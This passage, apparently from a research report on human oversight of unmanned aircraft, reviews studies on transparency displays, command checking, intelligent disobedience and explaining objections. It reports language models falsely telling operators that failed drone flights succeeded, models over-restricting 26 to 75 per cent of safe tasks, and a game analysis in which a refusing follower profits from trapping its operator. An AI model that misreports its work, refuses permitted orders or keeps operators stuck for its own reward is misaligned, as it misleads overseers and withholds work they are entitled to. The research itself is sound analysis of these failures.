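Other results are more encouraging. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* reviews earlier work, including a finding by Hussein and colleagues that people who had come to trust a simulated drone swarm through its transparency made more correct rejections. Trust that came mainly from the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study in which Gegoff and colleagues told participants in advance how reliable the advice would be. Transparency helped participants reject bad advice when they expected low reliability, but not when they expected high reliability, perhaps because they no longer read the explanations closely. This could limit the benefit of transparency in unmanned aircraft, which designers will try to make highly reliable.

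One remedy is for the machine to signal when its advice is doubtful. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 131 students, who each chose between two vehicles on 200 missions with advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. For about half the students, the display also labelled the advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident. Fuller explanations made decisions faster and more accurate and lowered reported workload, with or without the labels. The confidence labels made no overall difference. When advice was labelled "somewhat" confident, students rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, so the label changed how readily they agreed without improving their judgment.

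A small addition to an explanation can also undo its benefit. In the experiments reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants guided a simulated convoy while a program called RoboLeader suggested changes of route. One group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw a reason such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw the suggestion, the reason and the age of the report, such as "1 hour". In the first experiment, the reason made people less complacent and improved their choices of route. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, adding the age of the report removed the gain. Participants may not have known how to use the age, since fog reported an hour ago may have cleared. The groups with the least and the most information chose worse routes than the second group but reported more trust, which is a good reason not to judge a display by how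 much people trust the machine.

### Movement as a message

A machine can also reveal its goal by how it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities that designers often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can work it out early. The direct route is usually predictable, but it may not be legible, because at first it can look much like the route to somewhere else.

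To produce legible motion, the software runs goal inference in reverse. It models an observer who applies Bayes' rule to the path so far, and searches for a path that makes the observer confident of the true goal as soon as possible. One way to score a path is to average P(true goal | path so far) over the whole journey, giving early moments more weight. The software can then subtract a penalty for extra distance to avoid excessive detours.

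Suppose two farmhouses stand four kilometres apart, one due west of the other, and an aircraft starts ten kilometres south of the point midway between them. The aircraft is going to the western farmhouse, but an observer at first considers both equally likely. The observer judges each goal by the formula from the previous section, e^(−βd), where d is the extra distance a path would add for that goal and β is 2 per kilometre.

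| After 3.2 km | Distance left to western farmhouse | Distance left to eastern farmhouse | Observer's estimate for western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying straight to the western farmhouse | 7.0 km | 7.35 km | 67% |
| Swinging west first, then turning north | 7.5 km | 8.5 km | 88% |

The wider path is half a kilometre longer, but it lets the observer be fairly sure of the destination with most of the flight still to go.

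Legible motion could suit a synthetic wingman that has to keep radio silence, because the fighter pilot can infer its goal from its path without receiving a message. But an enemy can do the same. Legible motion also doesn't show why a machine has a particular goal, and it only works if the observer can see the path in time.

### Showing the machine's guess

Motion is a particularly poor guide when the machine is acting on its own guess about what the operator wants. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied this problem in shared control, where a person and a machine steer together. Their 25 participants moved a robot arm with a game controller while software guessed which object they were reaching for. The software combined the two sources of control as follows:

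arm movement = (1 − α) × person's input + α × software's input

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the software's confidence. If the software confidently picks the wrong object, it pulls the arm away from the right one, and the person has to guess why.

Participants put groceries on shelves and then sorted recycling from a more cluttered table. They did each task by controlling the arm manually, with assistance but no explanation, and with assistance plus each of four kinds of feedback. A simple visual display drew a box around the object the software had inferred. A fuller one drew boxes around all the candidates, with a label and a confidence score for each. One spoken version named the object whenever the guess changed, and the other listed every candidate with a confidence above 40 per cent. The same software inferred goals and moved the arm in all the assisted conditions.

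All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time that the software's guess matched the participant's assigned goal. They also reduced the number of times the guess changed, which the researchers used as an indirect measure of how often people had to correct the arm. The four didn't differ significantly on either measure, so participants gained no clear benefit from seeing the full range of the software's beliefs. With only 25 participants, though, the study could have missed a small benefit.

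The effects on trust were less consistent. Only the simple visual display raised it significantly over unexplained assistance, and only in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. In the shelving task, 52 per cent of participants preferred the fuller visual display, but only 16 per cent did in the sorting task, where 48 per cent chose the simple one. One participant said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." The fuller spoken version was the least popular of the four kinds of feedback, probably because people can skip part of a screen but have to wait for a voice to finish.

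The same idea would help with the farmhouse. If the operator enters a waypoint on the road to avoid traffic and the display reads "Inferred goal: follow truck", the operator can see at once that the software has inferred the wrong goal. The message would be equally useful if the operator had mistyped the waypoint. Adding "77 per cent" and an alternative goal at 23 per cent would help much less, because avoiding traffic isn't among the listed goals.

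### Content, timing and channel

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) combines all these choices in one framework, which classifies each message by its transparency level, the level of the task it concerns and the sense it uses. The task level can be operational (an immediate action), tactical (the next few steps) or strategic (the overall goal). The message can be visual, auditory or haptic (felt through touch). Each of the three dimensions has three options, which gives 27 combinations.

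Their examples differ in the level of the message, its content and the sense it uses. A delivery drone beeps as it descends to alert bystanders to its current state, which is an operational message. An industrial robot makes a worker's wearable device vibrate when the two are ready to drill together, which they class as a tactical message about reasoning. A car projects two routes to the airport onto the road, with times and costs, so that the driver can compare these strategic predictions. Mapping messages this way can show designers that they have put everything on a screen, and it can reveal combinations that few people have tried, such as strategic messages by touch.

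Li and colleagues put goals at transparency level 2 and planned actions at level 3, whereas Chen and colleagues put both at level 1 in the original model. An experiment that finds "level 3" useful may therefore be weak evidence about another team's "level 3" display.

Li and colleagues also recommend giving level 1 messages immediately and saving level 3 messages for quiet moments. This conflicts with the suggestion that a hurried operator may need the expected result more than the reason. The task level can help settle the conflict. A forecast of fuel at the end of the patrol can wait, but at Nogales the message "Taking control will close the fuel valve" would have been needed immediately. The design space is a tool for thinking about such choices and comes with worked examples, but no experiment has yet shown that designers who use it build better displays.

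### No time to read

The main objection is that pilots don't have time to read explanations. At a training and simulation conference on December 1, 2026, Lieutenant General Cropsey warned that connecting pilots to CCAs and all their sensors could "risk drowning people in the data", as Trevithick reports. Estimates of the number of CCAs per crewed fighter have ranged from three to eight. The three messages about the intruder contain 32 words. If eight aircraft sent that much at once, the pilot would have 256 words to read, which would take about a minute without interruption. Even the level 1 messages alone would take around 12 seconds.

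Laboratory evidence only partly answers Cropsey. In 2021, Chen summarised research on the SAT model as showing better performance without a significant increase in workload. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, concludes that similar benefits are likely if designers present the information well. But Bond describes an experiment on a fishing task in which more transparency improved neither performance nor situation awareness, and participants became overwhelmed. The students in the IMPACT experiments also were not flying a fighter while they considered the planner's advice.

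Good graphics can reduce how much the operator has to read. Chen and colleagues describe a display that draws a proposed route as a dashed line, which becomes solid once the operator approves it. In another design, vehicles that can reach the target sooner have larger symbols, and each symbol's opacity shows how well the vehicle's equipment suits the task. The operator can then quickly see why the planner passed over the nearest vehicle. In the intruder example, a dashed line leading out of the patrol area would convey the first message without text.

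A more ambitious answer is to do much of the explaining before and after the mission, as Christopher Miller, one of the designers of Playbook, has argued. Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues developed this idea for an Air Force system that defends against small drones in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (2022). The system recommends responses to an approaching drone but doesn't explain why a particular response is unavailable. It can also act on its own under some conditions, which confuses operators who don't know those conditions.

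Barber and colleagues propose teaching the system's purpose and basic design in training, then using the briefing before each mission to explain how it will behave under that day's rules. During the mission, the system would then need to give only short updates and critical clarifications. Afterwards, operators could review moments that had puzzled them and correct their understanding of the system. In the patrol example, the pilot would learn at the briefing that the aircraft pursues intruders unless it has a friendly aircraft to protect. The pilot might then notice that nobody had listed the tanker as one to protect. Even if the pilot missed this, the message "Leaving patrol area to pursue intruder" would be enough to understand what had gone wrong.

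The proposal is plausible but largely untested. Barber and colleagues wrote that earlier studies had measured the benefits of transparency only during the task. They planned an experiment with six groups, but their paper reports no results. One group would receive explanations at every stage, one at none, and each of the other four at all stages but one. Over repeated missions, the researchers would measure trust, reliance and how well people and software shared an understanding of the task. They also foresaw that no group could go entirely without transparency, because an operator needs some basic information, such as fuel levels, to do the job.

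Explaining in advance works best for stable rules, and it depends on people remembering the rules when they need them. A crew trained in the Global Hawk's speed rule would still have needed to see the speed for that taxi leg.

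## How can a machine tell that an instruction is probably mistaken?

Displaying the Global Hawk's taxi speed would have helped only if someone in the crew had noticed it. Software can compare each command with the information it has and object when the two conflict. Some of these checks only compare a number with a limit, while others need a model of the operator's goal.

### Four checks on a command

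The simplest check compares a command with fixed physical and legal limits, such as a maximum speed or the edge of closed airspace. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, describe DroneServer, a program that passes commands from a language model to a drone's autopilot and tests each one against limits on altitude, speed and position. In 110 simulated flights, they told models to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, outside the permitted zone. The models declined in 48 flights and issued the command in the other 62, and DroneServer blocked it every time. The checks typically took about 0.12 milliseconds. *PEACE* (2026) describes a drone agent in which a separate service rejects any action that would breach the altitude limit or the boundary.

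A limit catches a mistaken instruction only if the limit fits the situation. The Global Hawk's flight limits allowed the command to taxi at 155 knots, but a limit of, say, 20 knots on every taxi leg would have stopped it.

Checking the speed against the rest of the plan could have caught the error even without a taxi speed limit, because the route included a turn. An aircraft moving at speed v around a curve of radius r needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. At 155 knots, or about 80 metres per second, a turn with an assumed radius of 50 metres would need 128 m/s², which is about 13 times the acceleration of gravity and more than any tyre's grip could provide. At 15 knots, the same turn would need only 1.2 m/s².

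Simulation predicts the result of the whole plan from a model of the aircraft and its surroundings. Designers then only have to define the outcomes they want to avoid, rather than anticipate every way two commands can conflict. But a prediction can go out of date. The agent in *PEACE* plans once and then carries out the plan, so if an obstacle appears during the mission, the agent doesn't deal with it until one of its actions fails.

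An order to circle the wrong farmhouse may be legal, safe and consistent with the route, so none of these checks would catch it. To catch it, the machine has to compare the order's predicted result with the operator's goal, and it needs evidence of that goal from a source other than the suspect order.

| Check | What it requires | Effect on the 155-knot taxi command |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and legal limits | Limits for each phase of the mission, and the current phase | A taxi limit would have stopped it, but a flight limit would not |
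| The rest of the plan | The route, its turns and the other commands | The turn would have shown that the speed was impossible |
| Simulation | A map, the aircraft's current state and a model of how it moves | The simulated aircraft would have left the pavement |
| The operator's goal | The purpose of the leg, from an independent source | The predicted crash would have conflicted with reaching the servicing area |

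The taxi limit is the simplest of these and would have been enough. The others are useful mainly for mistakes that nobody has written a limit for.

### Five conditions for accepting an order

Robotics researchers have also asked what should be true before a machine accepts an order. *Sorry, I Can’t Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions. The examples below apply them to an unmanned aircraft.

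| Condition | What the machine has to establish | An order that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether it knows how to do the task | The operator calls a search play that this aircraft's software doesn't include |
| Capacity | Whether it is physically able to do the task | The operator asks for infrared pictures after the infrared camera has failed |
| Goal priority and timing | Whether it can do the task now | An order to inspect a bridge arrives while the aircraft is guarding a convoy |
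| Social role and obligation | Whether this person's role obliges it to obey | A camera operator tries to move a boundary that only the mission commander may change |
| Normative permissibility | Whether the task would break a rule or principle | The operator orders a descent through another aircraft's altitude |

Their software first establishes that someone has given it an order, then looks for a known way to carry it out. Next it applies a rule about obligation and permission:

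obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to achieve it and no rule permits it not to. One such rule permits the robot to decline any task that could harm someone, including the robot itself. Finally, the software checks whether the task has failed and, if so, looks up the reason.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this with a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no surface ahead, and it declined and gave that reason. It declined again when the person repeated the order. The person then promised to catch it and gave the order again, and the robot walked. The promise worked because the rule about falling allowed exceptions.

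The demonstration shows how an operator can make an apparently bad order reasonable by supplying a missing fact, but the robot accepted the operator's promise without checking it. An aircraft that dropped its objection whenever the operator gave a reassuring reply would offer little protection against an operator who was confident but wrong.

The order to taxi at 155 knots would have met the first four conditions. The Global Hawk's software could direct a taxi, the aircraft could reach that speed, nothing more urgent was going on, and the order came from the right crew. The order would have failed only the fifth condition, permissibility, and only if the software had predicted the crash. The five conditions therefore classify the reasons for declining an order, but the machine still needs the checks described earlier to find out whether each condition holds.

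The safety rule also has no measure of probability. Almost any flight could harm someone, so an aircraft that followed the rule literally could decline nearly every order. A practical version has to account for the likelihood of harm and the consequences of declining.

### Judging the plan instead of the command

A guide dog learns to stay put when its handler tells it to cross in front of a car. This is an example of intelligent disobedience, which means departing from an instruction to serve the goal or safety of the person who gave it. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, set out five steps that a robot would need to do the same. Here is how they might apply when an operator diverts an unmanned aircraft to photograph a bridge on its way home:

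1. **Global objectives.** The aircraft's software holds standing goals, such as landing with fuel in reserve.
2. **Local objectives.** It works out what the operator wants now, which is a picture of the bridge.
3. **Plan recognition.** It infers how the operator means to get that picture, perhaps by following the valley to the bridge and then flying straight home.
4. **Consistency check.** It compares this plan with its objectives and finds that the aircraft would land with less than its fuel reserve.
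5. **Mediation.** It looks for a way to resolve the conflict, such as photographing the bridge from further away.

Checking only the next command would miss this problem, because the aircraft has plenty of fuel to reach the first waypoint. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) makes the same distinction between rejecting a command, which means deciding whether to carry out one instruction, and intelligent disobedience, which also considers the plan that the instruction serves. A guide robot might find that the next turn is safe but that the route leads to a crossing its handler can't safely use. If it proposes another route before the turn, the handler can still reach the destination.

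Before the Grand Forks crash, software that checked the pilot's altitude command against the route could have shown the crew the conflict while they still had time to send a new route.

Considering the plan can also prevent false objections. A steep descent may look like a typing error until the software finds that the aircraft is approaching a short runway in a valley. But the machine often has to guess the plan. In the bridge example, the operator may have arranged for the aircraft to land at a nearer airfield, which would make the fuel warning wrong. Mirsky and Stone suggest asking for clarification when a plan does not seem to serve the operator's immediate aim, and measuring how often a robot resolves a conflict without disobeying.

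### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

Game theory offers a more precise way to study when a machine should refuse. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the human as a leader and the machine as a follower. The leader proposes an action, and the follower either obeys, in which case the action takes place, or disobeys, in which case nothing changes.

Every possible action either reaches the goal, causes harm or does neither. The leader can recognise the actions that reach the goal but can't tell harmful actions from the remaining ones. The follower can distinguish all three kinds. These are the rewards for a single move:

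| Proposed action | If the follower obeys | If the follower disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | Leader +1, follower 0 | Leader 0, follower −1 |
| Causes harm | Leader −1, follower −1 | Leader 0, follower +1 |
| Does neither | Leader 0, follower 0 | Leader 0, follower −1 |

In a one-move game, the follower does best by refusing harmful actions and obeying all others. If an available action reaches the goal, the leader proposes it and the follower obeys. If none does, the leader can propose anything and expect a reward of 0, because the follower will refuse any harmful action.

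Longer games introduce what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a group of situations from which no harmless action leads to the goal. Suppose storms surround an unmanned aircraft. The operator proposes one route home after another, and the aircraft refuses each because it crosses a storm, so the aircraft stays safe but never gets home. In the game, the follower earns a point for every harmful proposal it refuses, so it can benefit from staying in the trap indefinitely.

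Hornig and Mirsky argue that players who play well avoid such traps whenever the goal is reachable. Their proof works backwards from the end of the game. When the goal is one move away, the leader can keep proposing the action that reaches it, and the follower obeys because it loses a point each time it refuses. When the goal is further away, the leader proposes a mixture of actions and relies on the follower to block the harmful ones.

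The argument seems incomplete for those earlier moves. Suppose one harmless action leads towards the goal and another leads into a trap, and the leader can't tell them apart. The follower could lose one point by refusing the useful action, wait for the leader to propose the other, and then earn points in the trap for ever. This example suggests that the follower may need a reward for reaching the goal, although Hornig and Mirsky consider it an advantage that none is needed. Rewarding a machine for each justified objection could likewise give it an incentive to keep its operator in situations where mistakes are common.

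Hornig and Mirsky translate the game into Markov decision processes to apply it to a sequence of decisions. In these models, each action produces a reward and a new state, and the next decision starts from that state. Obeying moves both players to the next state, while disobeying leaves them where they are. The leader's version is only partially observable because the leader can't see which states are harmful. Engineers can then train a follower with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's choices according to the rewards they bring.

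Several assumptions limit how well the game applies to aircraft. The game's world doesn't change by itself, but an aircraft circling among storms is running out of fuel. The follower always identifies harm correctly, and the leader is never wrong about which actions reach the goal, whereas the Global Hawk's crew ordered a taxi that they wrongly expected to end safely.

### Why most objections could be wrong

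A real checker will make errors, and mistaken commands are rare, so even an accurate checker can produce mostly false objections. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 commands are mistaken. A checker flags 90 per cent of the mistaken commands and 2 per cent of the correct ones. On average, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken commands | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Correct commands | 19.9 | 975.1 | 995 |
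| All commands | 24.4 | 975.6 | 1,000 |

Suppose five of 1,000 commands are mistaken, and a checker detects 90 per cent of the mistaken commands but wrongly objects to 2 per cent of the correct ones. On average, it would raise about 24 objections, of which only 4.5, or 18 per cent, would be right, because correct commands far outnumber mistaken ones.

Flagging all five mistakes would raise the share of objections that are right only slightly, to 20 per cent. Reducing false flags from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent instead would raise it to 69 per cent. This favours checks such as the taxi speed limit, which correct commands almost never fail.

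A designer can also use the less precise checks where mistakes are more common. If 50 of every 1,000 commands during handovers were mistaken, 70 per cent of the original checker's objections would be correct, so the software could be useful then even if it were a nuisance in cruising flight.

### When an objection is worth its cost

An objection that is probably wrong can still be worth making. Let p be the probability that the command is mistaken, given what the machine has found. Let M be the harm from missing a mistake and I the harm from interrupting the operator.

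If the machine says nothing, the expected cost is p × M. If it objects and the operator corrects any mistake, the cost is I. Objecting is therefore cheaper when p × M is greater than I, or:

p > I ÷ M

Suppose a mistaken waypoint would waste 20 minutes of flight, and interrupting the operator to object is as bad as losing one minute. The machine should object when the chance of a mistake exceeds 5 per cent, so the 18 per cent in the example is enough. In air combat, the same interruption might be as bad as losing ten minutes. The threshold then rises to 50 per cent, and the machine should accept the waypoint or wait for a quieter moment to object.

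The threshold for objecting can be very low when a mistake would be expensive. If we value an interruption at $1,000, an objection would have been worthwhile even if the chance of the Global Hawk's $5.3 million accident was only about 1 in 5,300.

The rule assumes that the operator always corrects the mistake after an objection. If that happens only with probability h, the benefit falls and the threshold becomes I ÷ (h × M). If the operator responds to only half of the justified objections, a mistake has to be twice as likely before objecting is worthwhile. False objections can also reduce h over time, so a machine that counts only the seconds lost to each interruption will object too often.

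### How language models handle faulty orders

Recent tests show that language models are much better at refusing obviously harmful orders than at finding hidden hazards. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on written descriptions of household tasks. Twelve refused between 82.8 and 99.1 per cent of the obviously harmful orders, and the smallest model refused 63.3 per cent.

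Other orders in the same test were reasonable but needed a precaution, such as removing a sandwich's flammable wrapping before toasting it. All 13 models rightly accepted these orders, but the best one produced a safe and workable plan only 44.75 per cent of the time. Its most common error was to leave out a necessary step. These models are now old, but the result shows why testing only refusals is a poor way to judge whether a model can predict the effects of a command.

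In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested how six models handled impossible or unclear orders, using 6,069 faulty instructions paired with images from robotics datasets. Some instructions contradicted themselves, some named an object that wasn't there, and others could have referred to several objects. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, withheld action on 39.0 per cent of them, while Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which is designed to plan for robots, did so on 16.5 per cent. On average, the models withheld action on only 2.6 per cent of the ambiguous instructions, tending instead to choose one of the possible objects and carry on.

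Telling the models that they could decline, and showing them examples, made them refuse much more often. In a subset of 1,000 tasks, the robotics model's refusal rate rose from 18.2 to 93.6 per cent. More reasoning lowered the rate for the GPT-5.4 models, perhaps because it helped them devise workarounds. But every instruction in the test was faulty, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. The gain from prompting therefore doesn't show that the models became better at telling bad orders from good ones.

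*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into a robot arm's movements. It included valid tasks and versions of each with a false or impossible premise, such as a missing object. The models still completed the original task in 22.5 to 77.2 per cent of the runs with invalid premises. Even when they failed, the arm often moved towards the original object as usual and went wrong later. Counting every unfinished task as a refusal would therefore have made the models look more cautious than they were.

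Instructing these models to check the premises first gave mixed results. The completion rate of one model, π0-FAST, fell by 20.8 percentage points on tasks with invalid premises, but by 38.8 points on valid tasks. The instruction seems to have disrupted its work generally.

A machine with only a partial view must also decide when to stop looking. *VLN-NF* (2026) tests robots that receive directions to an object that doesn't exist. They can't tell from a single view that the object is absent, so they have to explore. Adding a "not found" option to an existing navigation system could make it stop searching too early. If an unmanned aircraft is looking for a truck, reporting too soon that the order is mistaken could be as unhelpful as searching endlessly.

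*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these tests, measures false objections directly. It uses 1,632 tasks with computer-generated scenes, shown as single images or sequences. A model has to choose a suitable response, identify the risk and propose a workable action. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall scores of the existing models, making complete and correct decisions on 56.1 per cent of the single images and 61.5 per cent of the sequences.

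The six closed models, which aren't available to download, approved at most 0.7 per cent of the harmful goals in single images and 2.5 per cent in sequences. But they unnecessarily restricted between 26.3 and 75.4 per cent of the safe tasks, by refusing, asking a question or adding a precaution. If a checker flagged correct commands at even the lowest of these rates, it would raise about 262 false objections in the earlier example of 1,000 commands. Even if it caught all five mistakes, fewer than 2 per cent of its objections would be right. Everyday commands would probably cause fewer false objections than scenes designed to test safety, but the rate would have to be far lower before an operator could work with such a checker.

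Safety training can make this problem worse. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 examples. After training, the model approved none of the harmful goals in sequences, down from 13.9 per cent, but it restricted 71.9 per cent of safe sequences, up from 47.4 per cent.

### When the machine's picture of the world is wrong

All these checks depend on the machine's own information. With the Fire Scout's altimeter falsely reading two feet, the order to land was within limits and fitted the plan. A simulation would have shown the gentle landing the operator wanted. A more sophisticated check would also have missed the mistake if it used the same altitude.

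Language models can also be wrong about what a drone has done. In Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, 124 flights failed, and the models reported 62 of those as successes. In 23 of the 62, DroneServer had sent a true message that read as though the task was finished. Most often, the word "success" meant only that the autopilot had accepted a movement command, but the model treated it as confirmation that the drone had arrived. Five more false reports repeated an incorrect status from the server, and the remaining 34 had no basis in the server's messages. A model that wrongly treats the drone as having reached its destination may not detect that an order to land is mistaken.

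DroneServer partly guards against missing information. When its data on the aircraft is out of date, it blocks commands that start a movement but still allows those that bring the aircraft back safely. This doesn't help when the data is recent but false, and Ramos Silva and Burke state that their safety results assume correct data from the aircraft.

A second source of information can reveal some false readings. Suppose each of two altimeters gives a seriously wrong height on one flight in 1,000. If their faults are independent, both will be wrong on only one flight in a million. But if both are radar altimeters that share antennas, damage to those antennas may make them fail together, and the second adds almost nothing. An altimeter that measures air pressure would be a better second source because it doesn't use the antennas.

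A conflict between two readings still doesn't show which one is correct. A helicopter that may have landed can keep its engine running until someone confirms its height, but many decisions have no such safe default. If two fuel gauges disagree, for example, turning back may needlessly abandon an important mission, while continuing may lose the aircraft. And if every source gives the same false value, the command will pass every check.

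## How should a machine explain its objection, and do operators heed it?

When a check finds a conflict, the machine still has to choose a response. Blocking every suspicious command will keep interrupting the mission with false objections, but if the machine only logs the conflict, the aircraft may leave the pavement before anyone reads the entry. For the mediation step of intelligent disobedience, Mirsky lists three options: propose another plan, ask for clarification or override the command. Designers of unmanned systems need to divide the options slightly more finely.

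### From a question to a refusal

The table matches five responses to the time available, the confidence of the check and whether the operator could undo the harm. The examples are invented.

| Response | Time available | Confidence of the check | Can the harm be undone? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Enough for a reply | Low, because the order has several plausible meanings | Either | "Two farmhouses match. North or south of the river?" |
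| Warn and carry on | Little, or the operator is busy | Moderate | Yes | "New waypoint adds 20 minutes. Proceeding." |
| Propose an alternative | Enough to compare two plans | High, and the goal is clear | Either | "Fuel too low for this route. The valley route leaves the full reserve." |
| Hold for confirmation | Waiting is safe | Moderate or high | No | "Not taxiing yet. Confirm planned speed of 155 knots." |
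| Refuse | Too little for an exchange, or a reply could not make the order safe | Very high | No | "Not descending. Another aircraft is directly below." |

A machine can combine these, for example by holding a command while it proposes an alternative. Holding works only where waiting is safe. A Global Hawk on a taxiway can wait, but software that held the landing command for an aircraft on final approach with little fuel would itself be making a dangerous choice.

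A rough calculation helps to choose between warning and holding. Let p be the probability that the command is mistaken, M the harm if nobody corrects it, and s the share of that harm that happens before the operator can react to a warning. Let D be the cost of the delay if the machine holds the command. If the operator corrects the mistake either way, holding is better when:

p × s × M > D

The checker from the previous section was right in 18 per cent of its objections. If it objects to a waypoint that would waste 20 minutes if wrong, and the operator normally responds after a tenth of the detour, warning the operator and carrying on would waste 0.18 × 0.1 × 20, or 0.36 minutes, on average. If holding would delay the aircraft by a minute, it should warn and carry on. For the Global Hawk's taxi order, s, the share of the harm done before the operator responds, was close to 1. Waiting would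 have done little harm, so holding would have been better even if a mistake was unlikely. When the order is to dodge another aircraft, D, the harm from delay, may outweigh everything else in the calculation.

### Two models of the same plan

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a refusal needs reasons. A machine usually holds far more information than an operator can use, so it has to choose which facts to give. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) propose one method for choosing them. They start from the observation that people and machines judge a plan by different models, so a plan that is best in the machine's model can look foolish in the operator's. Listing the machine's own reasons doesn't help if the operator doesn't know the fact they depend on.

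A model here has three parts: the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions, with what each action requires, changes and costs. Call the machine's model R and the operator's model H. The machine's plan, π, is the cheapest in R but not in H. An explanation, E, is a set of corrections to H, each of which brings it into line with R on one point. The explanation is complete if the machine's plan is then as cheap as any other:

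C(π, H + E) = C\*(H + E)

C is the plan's cost in the corrected model, or infinity if the plan would fail, and C\* is the cost of the best possible plan in that model. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that meets this condition.

The software finds it by searching through possible versions of the operator's model:

1. Start with the operator's model as it is.
2. Test whether the machine's plan is the best one in this version. If it is, stop and report the corrections made so far.
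3. If not, list every point on which this version still differs from the machine's model, and make a new version for each with that one point corrected.
4. Take the untested version with the fewest corrections and return to step 2.

The search tries smaller sets of corrections first, so the first set that works is as small as possible. To save time, it starts with corrections that affect actions in the machine's plan or in the plan the operator expected.

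The example in the 2017 paper is Fetch, a wheeled robot that can topple if it moves with its arm out. It has to tuck in its arm and crouch before moving, and tucking makes it crouch automatically. Someone who knows none of this sees no reason for the robot to tuck its arm before carrying a block across a room. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify the plan. But if they later learn that moving also requires a crouch, the plan looks wrong again, because it contains no separate crouch. An explanation that remains valid after such discoveries needs two facts, that moving requires a crouch and that tucking includes one. An objection in flight should usually use the shorter explanation, while a briefing before a long mission has time for the longer one.

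### The taxi order, explained

This example, with invented times, shows how the search might run if the Global Hawk had been able to predict the result of its taxi order. The crew believe the planned speed is ordinary. In their model, taxiing now takes five minutes, while holding to correct the plan takes seven and achieves nothing extra.

| Fact added to the crew's model | Taxi now | Hold and correct the plan | Best choice for the crew |
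|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes | 7 minutes | Taxi |
| This leg belongs to the contingency plan | 5 minutes | 7 minutes | Taxi |
| The leg's two waypoints differ in altitude | 5 minutes | 7 minutes | Taxi |
| The planned speed is 155 knots | Fails at the turn | 7 minutes | Hold |

The difference in altitude caused the error, but telling the crew about it would not have helped unless they also knew the planning software's speed rule. Telling them the speed would have been enough, because they already knew that no aircraft can take a taxiway turn at 155 knots. Someone who didn't know there was a turn ahead would need to be told that too. So the shortest sufficient explanation depends on what the listener already knows.

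| Message | What the crew can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Command rejected." | Send it again, or start looking for a fault |
| "Waypoint altitude difference exceeds threshold." | Call a programmer |
| "Holding. Planned taxi speed is 155 knots." | Recognise the mistake and correct it |
| "Holding. Planned taxi speed is 155 knots. Turn ahead needs 15 or less. Set 15?" | Correct it with one reply |

"Command rejected" can do harm because a crew could take it for a software fault, as the Nogales crew did with the closed fuel valve, and look for a way around it. The last message includes more than the minimum, which saves the crew a calculation. Its drawback is that accepting the suggestion takes less thought than checking it.

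Computing explanations can be slow. In one test problem, the search took 18 seconds when the two models differed on three points and almost two hours when they differed on ten. For common mistakes, such as a wrong taxi speed, engineers could work out the deciding fact in advance and store the message. Explanations are also not always short. In two of the three test domains, Chakraborti and colleagues could explain a plan with one to three of ten differences, but in the third they needed at least four of five.

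### How people respond to model corrections

A follow-up with the same title by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method in a mock search and rescue task. Rubble had blocked some paths in a building and opened others, so the robot's map no longer matched the commander's. In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained its routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. The 12 who were not told to be brief tended to mark every difference. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the minimal ones the software would have produced.

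In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation. After an explanation, they judged most routes correctly. The researchers warned them that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, but never showed them one. The study therefore indicates that corrections can convince people that a good plan is good, but not whether people would notice if the robot's explanation justified a bad one.

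The same study measured the alternative to explaining, in which the robot does what the person expects. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Plans that already made sense on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16.

When a machine questions an order, the operator wants to know what is wrong with the order, which is a narrower question than why the machine's plan is best. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method to that question. Its system helps a fire chief plan a response, and the chief can propose an alternative to the system's plan. The system then looks for the smallest set of corrections that shows why the alternative would fail. If the alternative would work but be less efficient, the system reports the difference and lets the chief keep the alternative. This rule is sensible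 for objections too, since an operator may have good reasons for choosing a slower route.

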